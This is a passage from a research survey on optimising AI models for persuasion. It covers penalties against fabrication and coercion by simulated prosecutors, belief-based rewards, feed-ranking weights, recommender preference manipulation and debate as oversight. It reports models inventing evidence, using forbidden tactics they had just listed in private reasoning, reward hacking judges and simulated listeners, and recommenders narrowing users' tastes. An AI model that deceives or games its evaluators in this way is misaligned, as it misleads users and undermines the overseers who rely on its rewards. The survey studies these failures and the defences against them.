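The simplest remedy, guidance, added definitions of all 42 strategies to the prosecutor's instructions and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any RL, this slightly reduced the use of misaligned strategies. The second remedy added clean examples. Either the prosecutor model itself or GPT-5.4-mini argued 200 of the training cases, and the team trained the prosecutor to imitate 614 of the resulting games, none of which contained a misaligned strategy.

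After either remedy, the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies once RL began to reward belief change alone, but those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer than the others. Some prosecutors correctly listed the forbidden strategies in their private reasoning and then used them anyway.

The third remedy changed the reward itself by adding a penalty:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

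Here *x_k* is 1 if the automated judge finds misaligned strategy *k* anywhere in the game and 0 otherwise. Using three such strategies carries a penalty of 0.9, as much as the prosecutor can gain by moving the stubborn juror from 0.1 to certainty. The table shows the reported changes in the number of misaligned strategies per game. All of these models also had the guidance in their instructions.

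| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| The model's own clean examples | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortions of fact. One reason may be that the penalty does not count individual false claims. The first fabrication in a game brings a penalty of 0.3, and five more do not increase it. A penalty for each fabricated claim might work better, but the team did not test one.

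The penalty also limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. With guidance and the penalty, the belief shift grew by 27 percent for the 4B model and 26 percent for the 8B model, compared with about 76 and 132 percent without any remedy. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples to guidance and the penalty raised the growth to 31 and 48.5 percent and further reduced misaligned strategies. This was the best combination the team found. A model rewarded for persuasion but penalized for bad tactics has to discover good ones, and the examples gave it some to start from. A model's own clean examples helped little once training with the penalty was under way.

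The last remedy trained the prosecutor to recognize fabrications, using invented claims, real evidence, paraphrases of real evidence, and real evidence with one detail changed. The prosecutor became almost perfect at telling true from false, yet it used about as many misaligned strategies as a prosecutor without this training. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies but did not make the model much better at recognizing fabrications. A model that can recognize a false claim may still make it if the reward favors the claim.

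Even the best combination left some misaligned strategies in place. It gave the two small models a balance of persuasiveness and good conduct similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The results were similar with a larger prosecutor, Qwen3-14B, and with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same model decided the penalties and judged the final results, so the prosecutors could have learned tactics that it overlooks. The human check partly addresses this concern, because it included games by prosecutors trained with the penalty.

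### Rewarding each change in belief

Wei and colleagues rewarded the prosecutor only for the juror's belief at the end of the game, which made it hard to tell which argument had worked. The UK reranker had the same problem. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, solved it by measuring a simulated listener's belief after every turn. They asked the listener yes-or-no questions in a temporary copy of the conversation, so neither the questions nor the answers appeared in the real one. The questions were whether the persuader understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener had become more open to the proposal.

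For each question, they subtracted the listener model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average of the three differences is the belief score *B*, which runs from −1 to 1, and the reward for turn *t* is half the change:

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If the score rises from −0.4 to 0.2, the persuader receives a reward of 0.3. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to half the change in the score. Unlike a reward for continued chatting, this reward does not grow just because the conversation gets longer.

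The team combined this reward with one for the outcome and trained Qwen3-4B on simulated conversations about subjects such as health care and personal finance. In 120 test scenarios, listeners fully accepted the proposal 52.5 percent of the time with the model trained on both rewards, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version trained only on outcomes. The model trained on both usually began by asking about the listener's concerns, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for commitment, as a good human adviser might.

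Giving the belief reward twice as much weight lowered full acceptance to 30 percent, although the listeners' final belief scores were about as high. The persuader had learned to make listeners receptive without getting them to agree, a clear case of reward hacking.

None of the three questions covers whether the persuader's claims are true or whether the listener feels pressured. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about pressure and lowering the reward if the listener answers "yes", but they have not tested this. A question about truth would be less useful, because the listener could report only whether it believed the claims.

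### Whether simulated listeners react as people do

All of this training depends on simulated listeners, which may respond to different things than people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with real people, who rated their belief after every message. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

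The team then gave simulated listeners a deliberately bad persuader, which just repeated that the claim was true or false. Ordinary language models instructed to play a listener moved 8 to 10 points (out of 100) more for this persuader than for GPT-5's arguments. One listener started with a 3 percent belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5 was supposed to lower that belief, but it stayed at 3 percent. When the bad persuader repeatedly said the claim was false, the listener's belief in it rose to 92 percent.

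This casts doubt on one strategy the prosecutors learned, which was to tell the juror that the probability of guilt is now over 90 percent. That may work well on a language model that has to output a probability, but less well on a person. The same doubt does not apply to fabricated evidence, which gives the listener a new reason to believe the claim.

Moore and colleagues built a more resistant listener by combining a language model with an explicit network of related beliefs, which the program updates after each argument. This listener moved 7 points less for the bad persuader than for GPT-5. It also ranked the bad persuader last of six, whereas the two ordinary simulated listeners ranked it first and second. A strategy that works on several ordinary language models may therefore exploit a weakness they share, so the success of Wei and colleagues' remedies with a second model as juror is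 only weak evidence of how they would work with human jurors.

The new listener is also unproven as a substitute for people. A language model judged its conversations about as humanlike as real ones, but the listener predicted the final beliefs of particular people only slightly better than the ordinary listeners did. The team did not test the bad persuader on real people.

People also differ in how they weigh evidence. The instructions for Wei and colleagues' juror called for Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. In one common model of human departures from it, which Cheng and colleagues used,

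$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. When α and β are both 1, the juror follows Bayes' rule, so a juror who starts at a 10 percent probability of guilt and hears evidence with a strength of 9 ends up at 50 percent. With the same starting point and evidence, a juror who underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) ends up at 25 percent, and one who gives too little weight to the starting point (α = 0.5) ends up at 75 percent. Cheng and colleagues found that small persuaders trained on a mixture of such listeners changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than those trained only on Bayesian ones. They did not measure fabrication, so it is unclear whether training on more varied listeners would lead to more or less of it.

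Simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier evidence that tests with simulated users can hide differences between demographic groups. This matters for targeting, where the harm falls on a minority.

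Tests of the trained models on real people have had mixed results. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's description in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, nearly the same as the 55.9 percent in simulation. But the test covered only sales, had only 38 participants, and did not check whether people preferred the misleading descriptions in particular.

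Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found no such transfer for conversations. They trained assistants to be helpful over several turns and had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user beat the untrained assistant only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58 percent of the time. Larger role-playing models did not help. El and Zou tested product descriptions, which are single messages, whereas in a conversation each unrealistic reply from the simulated user takes the exchange further from what a real user would do.

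How much realism matters depends on the claim. The rate of six fabrications per game comes from one trusting juror and is a poor guide to how often a commercial chatbot would invent evidence. The finding about vulnerable users requires much less realism. As Williams and colleagues argue, it is enough that a small minority of users would reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognize those users, even if most people's ratings would differ from the simulated ones.

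In some markets, the actual listener may be a language model. El and Zou point out that shoppers could have AI agents read product descriptions and buy for them. A seller trained on simulated customers would then be practicing on something close to its actual customers, and if repeating a claim swayed the simulated customers, it would sway the real buyers too.

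## Social media feeds: ranking posts by predicted reaction

Social media companies ranked posts by predicted reaction for years before companion apps did the same with chatbot replies. A feed ranker works much like best-of-N, except that other people write the candidates and the user sees dozens of them instead of one.

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people on Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred. Platforms therefore need a way to choose which posts to show. They earn money from advertising, so they want to keep users entertained. Because "entertaining" is too vague a goal to rank posts by, they predict reactions they can count and rank by those.

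### How X scores a post

X (2026) describes the process in the documentation for its published code. The "For You" feed gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model based on xAI's Grok then reads the user's history and estimates how likely that user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, share it, linger on it, mute its author, report it, and so on. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

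$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

Reactions that X wants have positive weights, and reactions such as blocking have negative ones. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores.

The weights became public in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that copying a post's link then had a weight of 20, replying 5, following the author 4, reposting 1 and liking 0.5. X has since changed some of them. Around the start of December, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, listed newer values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*: 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", which had been −43.2 in August.

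Suppose a user follows two friends who follow her back. One posts the correct new parking charges in their town. The other posts an angry, false claim that the charges have doubled. The weights below are Mick's, including the 20 for replies between people who follow each other. The probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Correct post: probability | Points | Angry post: probability | Points |
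|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 12% | 0.08 | 5% | 0.04 |
| Reply | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.60 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.2% | −0.11 | 0.5% | −0.28 |
| Total | | | 0.25 | | 0.44 |

The angry post ranks first because the user is more likely to reply to it. This outweighs the user being less than half as likely to like it and more than twice as likely to mark it "not interested". If the angry post's chance of "not interested" rose from 0.5 to just over 0.8 percent, the order would reverse. The actual parking charges do not affect either score.

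The weights apply to predictions about one reader, not to counts of what other people did. Some users mistakenly concluded from the August figures that one report (−234) cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted analysis of the code, explains that reports are so rare that their predicted probability is usually tiny and would hardly affect the score without a large weight. It also found a weight of 0.004 for each second the reader was predicted to spend on a post, so ten seconds added 0.04.

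X also adjusts a post's total score. In the August code, a second post by the same author kept 62.5 percent of its score, and posts from strangers kept 75 percent. More recently, X began labelling posts written to attract replies. According to X, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count toward its rank. Without its reply points, the angry post in the example would fall to −0.16. Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force, because the final switch is missing from the public code.

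X's published formula shows what the company prioritizes, but not how its model makes predictions. Wiedemann points out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code openly contained special measurements for Elon Musk's posts and for Republican and Democratic ones. Now that a large neural network makes the predictions, a similar bias could be in its weights, where nobody can find it by reading the code.

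### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021 show that the company turned this aim into a point system, in which a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30.

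A quarrel in the comments could therefore raise a post's ranking as much as a friendly exchange. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language. According to the Journal, a Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change.

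The Washington Post, also using internal documents, reported that Facebook began counting an angry emoji as five likes in 2017. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company lowered the emoji's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. This was the company's own analysis, known only through leaks, but it suggests that the weight on angry reactions had exposed users to more misinformation without producing much engagement.

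### Engagement ranking against chronological order

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's engagement-based feed with alternatives. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each tweet came from.

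| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

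The team predicted that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test how well their ranking algorithms bring users back. Readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including anger as well as happiness. They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, although Twitter's own randomized experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political content, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

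For each user, the researchers built a third timeline from the collected tweets that user valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. But it may have favored tweets that agreed with the reader's politics, and the same preference for agreement leads to sycophancy in chatbots.

Some of the difference the audit found may come from who wrote the tweets and not from how Twitter ranked them, because the algorithm, unlike the chronological list, could include strangers' tweets. Each participant rated a few tweets in a survey, so the audit cannot show how weeks of such a feed would affect them. The survey had no question about whether the tweets were true.

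A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked at values instead of emotions. It compared the feeds of 715 American users of X with the values those users said they held, such as humility or hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts that matched them. Users engaged more with posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm responded to even angry replies by showing them more such posts.

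One remedy is to let users choose what their feeds are ranked by. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that reranks feeds by the weights users give to the values they want to see. In two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could get feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein warns that such a feed could echo the user's own tastes.

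### What happens when people live with a different feed

Field experiments change people's actual feeds and follow them over time. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, as in the Twitter audit, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so its standard feed probably showed less content from such sources than usual.

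The chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization or political knowledge, but a more targeted change did affect polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by about 2 points out of 100. Seeing more cooled those feelings by a similar amount and made people angrier and sadder.

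These two results need not conflict. Switching to chronological order changes a feed in many ways at once, and some of the changes may offset each other. The Facebook users, for example, saw less incivility but more politics. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to do harm.

The effect of a feed algorithm may also depend on which feed users start with. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from chronological to algorithmic became more engaged and moved toward conservative positions on several issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was turned off.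 An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss its earlier effects.

### Making users easier to please

X's formula scores the reaction to each post separately. A ranker that plans over many sessions can also gain clicks by changing what the user will want next month. Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on 5 posts per session. Two sessions of celebrity feuds would get only 4 clicks each, but they would get her hooked, and she would click on 8 posts per session from then on. Over ten sessions, a ranker that considers one session at a time would never show her the feuds and would collect 50 clicks, while one that plans ahead would start with the feuds and collect 72.

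Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on training recommenders with reinforcement learning (RL) to raise long-term engagement. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which even a simple RL recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences. The simulated users became more polarized when they saw opposing views, and the recommender learned to exploit this without being programmed to polarize them.

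A company can get a similar result without RL. If engineers compare several short-sighted rankers in tests lasting months and keep the one that retains the most users, they may select one that happens to narrow users' tastes.

### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to detect such changes before releasing a new recommender. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the method infers them from choices. It represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u_t* and each item as a list *x*. The dot product *x · u_t* is the item's value to that user, and people choose high-value items more often.

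First, a neural network learns from past records to predict each user's next choice. It must first estimate the user's current preferences, which a fixed rule then converts into choice probabilities. Next, the team simulates a recommender that no one has used yet. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers some items, the simulated user picks one, and the program adds that choice to the history and repeats. Thousands of runs show how the new recommender would change people's preferences.

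The harder step is deciding which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They list a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust, and flag anything far from these for investigation. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would develop if the user saw randomly chosen items. The distance from a safe shift is

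$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

This measure compares how much users value the items they chose with how much they would have valued them if their preferences had changed only in the safe way. A large gap means that users value the items mainly because the recommender changed their preferences. The penalized recommender is then trained to maximize the value of its items under users' current, initial and natural preferences.

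The team tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

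Planning ahead without a penalty produced the most engaged users, but the items they ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising is unlikely to agree. The gains in the last two columns are also partly to be expected, since the training rewarded exactly those scores.

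In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate the recommender on the learned model of its users. With that model, the loss in engagement fell to 14 percent, and the penalized recommender still scored higher. But the model was least accurate for the unpenalized recommender, which is the one a safety check most needs to catch. It estimated that recommender's combined score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized recommender was nearly right.

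The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation. Its users behaved more predictably in some regions of preference space, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The experiment could not show whether the same is true of real users.

### Welcome changes of preference

A more basic objection is that people often want their tastes to change. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from her initial preferences and is glad she did. A system that minimized distance from those preferences would keep recommending what she already liked. Carroll and colleagues accepted this objection and added natural shifts because people's preferences change anyway.

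Random items, however, are an odd standard of what is natural. A random sample drawn from 400 million daily posts would be mostly irrelevant to any one person and in languages she cannot read, and it would still reflect whatever people post most. Her initial preferences may not be a neutral baseline either, if an earlier recommender shaped them.

Asking users afterwards whether they welcome the change is not a reliable test, because a person whose tastes have moved toward celebrity feuds will probably approve of them. A recommender trained on those answers could also gain approval by changing users' tastes. The method is better at showing that a recommender would move many people's tastes far in one direction than at judging whether that is acceptable, so that judgment can be left to humans.

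### From feeds to chatbots

Like feed ranking, training a chatbot on whether users write back confuses interest with irritation, since both can prompt a reply. It also rewards planning ahead. If a chatbot has memory and is trained for return visits, making a user more dependent on it could increase its reward, just as narrowing a user's tastes could for a recommender.

Feeds are much more selective than the chatbots described so far. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X picks about 35 posts from a few thousand. If 2,000 candidates have normally distributed scores, the top 35 average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.0 for the best of four replies. Posts by thousands of authors probably also differ more in accuracy than several replies from one model, so the same weak correlation between reactions and truth would do more damage in a feed.

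A ranker can promote a falsehood only if somebody has posted it. Authors learn which posts rank well, as the Polish party did, but this takes months, and each post has to appeal to a whole audience. A chatbot trained on reactions can write whatever scores best and tailor it to one reader, who sees no alternative replies and no comments from strangers pointing out the error.

For the same reason, some of these remedies are harder to apply to chatbots. A browser extension can rerank a feed because the posts already exist, but a chatbot user has no existing set of replies to rerank. Chatbots also have no chronological order to use as a baseline. For Carroll and colleagues' method, the closest substitute for random items might be the model before it was trained on reactions, or no chatbot at all. The choice of baseline matters because a good tutoring chatbot changes a student a great deal compared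 with no chatbot.

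## Debate: when choosing the most convincing argument helps a judge find the truth

The simulated prosecutors argued before a juror who heard no defence and could not read the evidence list. A defence lawyer would have pointed out that the handwritten note didn't exist. Debate, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2018, adds such an opponent. Two models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less than either model picks one of the answers. Each debater tries only to win, so it still chooses arguments by their predicted effect on the judge, but under some conditions the judge ends up closer to the truth.

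### A story the judge cannot read

The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used models far weaker than current ones. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and covered science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not.

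In each of three rounds, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of up to 150 words. For the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments and a preference model without access to the story picked the one it rated most persuasive, a method called best-of-N. A program marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

For comparison, the team ran the same questions with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. The adviser was a model that argued for one answer, with the same best-of-16 selection and quotation check, and the judge could question it. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

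| What the judge had | Accuracy of language-model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story scored about 92 percent, so debate recovered much of the accuracy lost when the judge couldn't read it. The team trained and screened 21 annotators to serve as the human judges. After a debate, they were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and they answered 94 percent of those correctly.

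The team then varied how persuasive the debaters and advisers were by using different language models and numbers of candidates. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive advisers.

### Why persuasiveness has opposite effects

Suppose the judge accepts the adviser's answer with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. Since each case occurs half the time, the judge's accuracy is

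$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If an adviser always persuades the judge, *a* and *b* both equal 1, and the judge's accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing. The language-model judges' accuracy was already close to that, at 54 percent, which means they accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

In a debate, the two sides' persuasiveness can cancel out. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, with separate ratings for arguing the correct answer (*R_C*) and the incorrect one (*R_I*). When copies of the same model argue both sides, the formula gives

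$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_C - R_I)/400}}$$

When the correct side is rated 200 points higher, the judge is right 76 percent of the time. If better selection raises both ratings by 100 points, accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises only if the correct side gains more, which is what the team found. In terms of the earlier correlation formula, persuasiveness and truth had become positively correlated. Each debater still chose only among arguments for its own side, so the correlation helped only because the judge then compared the two sides' arguments.

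One likely reason for the correct side's advantage is that the story contains more support for the correct answer. A debater who makes 16 attempts on that side has more good passages to find, and debaters with best-of-N used more verified quotations. A false account also gives the opponent something to attack. In the bakery example, a model defending yearly revenue of $3 million would have to answer an opponent who multiplied 40 by 25 by 300. The judge could settle the dispute by checking that multiplication, without understanding the rest of the plan.

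The original theory of debate generalizes this idea. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a judge can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result concerns what a judge could establish in principle, not what models learn when they train for debate, and the paper argues that learning should be central to the theory.

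The argument also assumes that the debaters have similar skill. If being right gives a debater a 200-point advantage but the dishonest debater is 200 points stronger, the judge's accuracy falls back to 50 percent. Using the same model on both sides largely avoided this problem. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually a poor choice of quotations.

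### What checking claims can and cannot do

Khan and colleagues also tested debates without quotations. Judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it. Judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one.

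But checking quotations was not enough, because language-model judges were right only 54 percent of the time when a single adviser had the same quotation tool. An adviser can mislead with real quotations by leaving out the passage that contradicts them, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to supply it.

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) studied the effect of checks in a game with no opposing debater. A sender model knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and tried to give a receiver model a favorable impression. The receiver could check half of the facts, but the game limited the number of checks and penalized each one. It also penalized the sender if a check exposed a false claim.

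The team varied the checking rules for one pair of models, Grok-4.1-Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. Without any checks, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about everything the sender mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared, but the sender left out more of the unfavorable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks, less so with limited checks, and least accurate with none.

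Limited checks can deter lies if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the sender gains 1 point for a false claim if the receiver doesn't check it and loses 4 points if the receiver does. On average, the sender then gains by lying only if the receiver checks fewer than one claim in five. This works only for claims the receiver can check, and it doesn't punish omissions.

In the main tournament between five models, those that persuaded well as senders tended to do poorly as receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second as a sender and fourth as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth as a sender and first as a receiver. A model that argues well may therefore be a poor choice of judge.

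### Rewarding victory or accuracy

If debate makes persuasiveness a good guide to truth, rewarding debaters for winning might work about as well as rewarding them for helping the judge reach the right answer. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using QuALITY stories and Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. They varied the models' instructions on how to argue and kept the weights fixed. They started with 35 short instructions, and in each of 20 generations they held tournaments, discarded the lower-ranked half, and had a language model write variations on the rest.

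Under the persuasion objective, an instruction earned a high rating by winning debates, whether or not its side was correct. Under the truth objective, two instructions shared a rating based on how often the judge chose correctly. In about 83 percent of the conditions, the instructions selected for persuasion had a smaller gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones than those selected for truth. The largest difference was 13.94 percentage points. The instructions selected for persuasion were also often at least as accurate on new questions.

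A method that learns nothing from its training questions has no gap between training and test accuracy, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a method is good. The truth objective often produced higher training accuracy, and some training sets had only three questions, which are easy to overfit. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, the truth objective had a slightly smaller gap than the persuasion objective. Persuasion-based selection's comparable accuracy on new questions is more informative, because that method had no access to the correct answers.

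It also rewarded lying. The starting instructions included a group on deception, such as "You invent data". In the run the paper shows in detail, logical argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A judge who cannot read the story benefits from a debate partly because the debaters quote from it. But the supervisor of a more capable AI may have all the information and still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate in this situation, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge who could see the whole problem decided whether the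 solution was correct.

Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, and it rose mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairs did not benefit. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges mostly summarized the critics' objections without checking them.

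These conditions are only a hypothesis, because they rest on five pairs, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later update by the same researchers that added mathematics problems, concluded that debate helps only if the judge exceeds a threshold of capability.

The judge's ability matters even more once the proposer chooses answers to win the judge's approval. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker Qwen model as the judge. The candidates were whole solutions, some right and some wrong, so selection could directly raise or lower the share of correct answers.

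On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but reduced its accuracy. When the judge read a critique of each solution first, the same selection increased accuracy. On a set of visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques was almost no better than using ordinary ones. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit.

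Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. When the judge's approval was the only reward, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*.

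| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45 percent of the gap to training with an answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This second result is more useful because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training with the judge alone.

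The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length over substance. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it also left less room for careful objections. Khan and colleagues had limited the length of arguments for the same reason. An opponent gives the judge better information only if it has no easier way to win the judge over.

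### Human judges

People may follow debates better than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most of them, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges had no verified quotations. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

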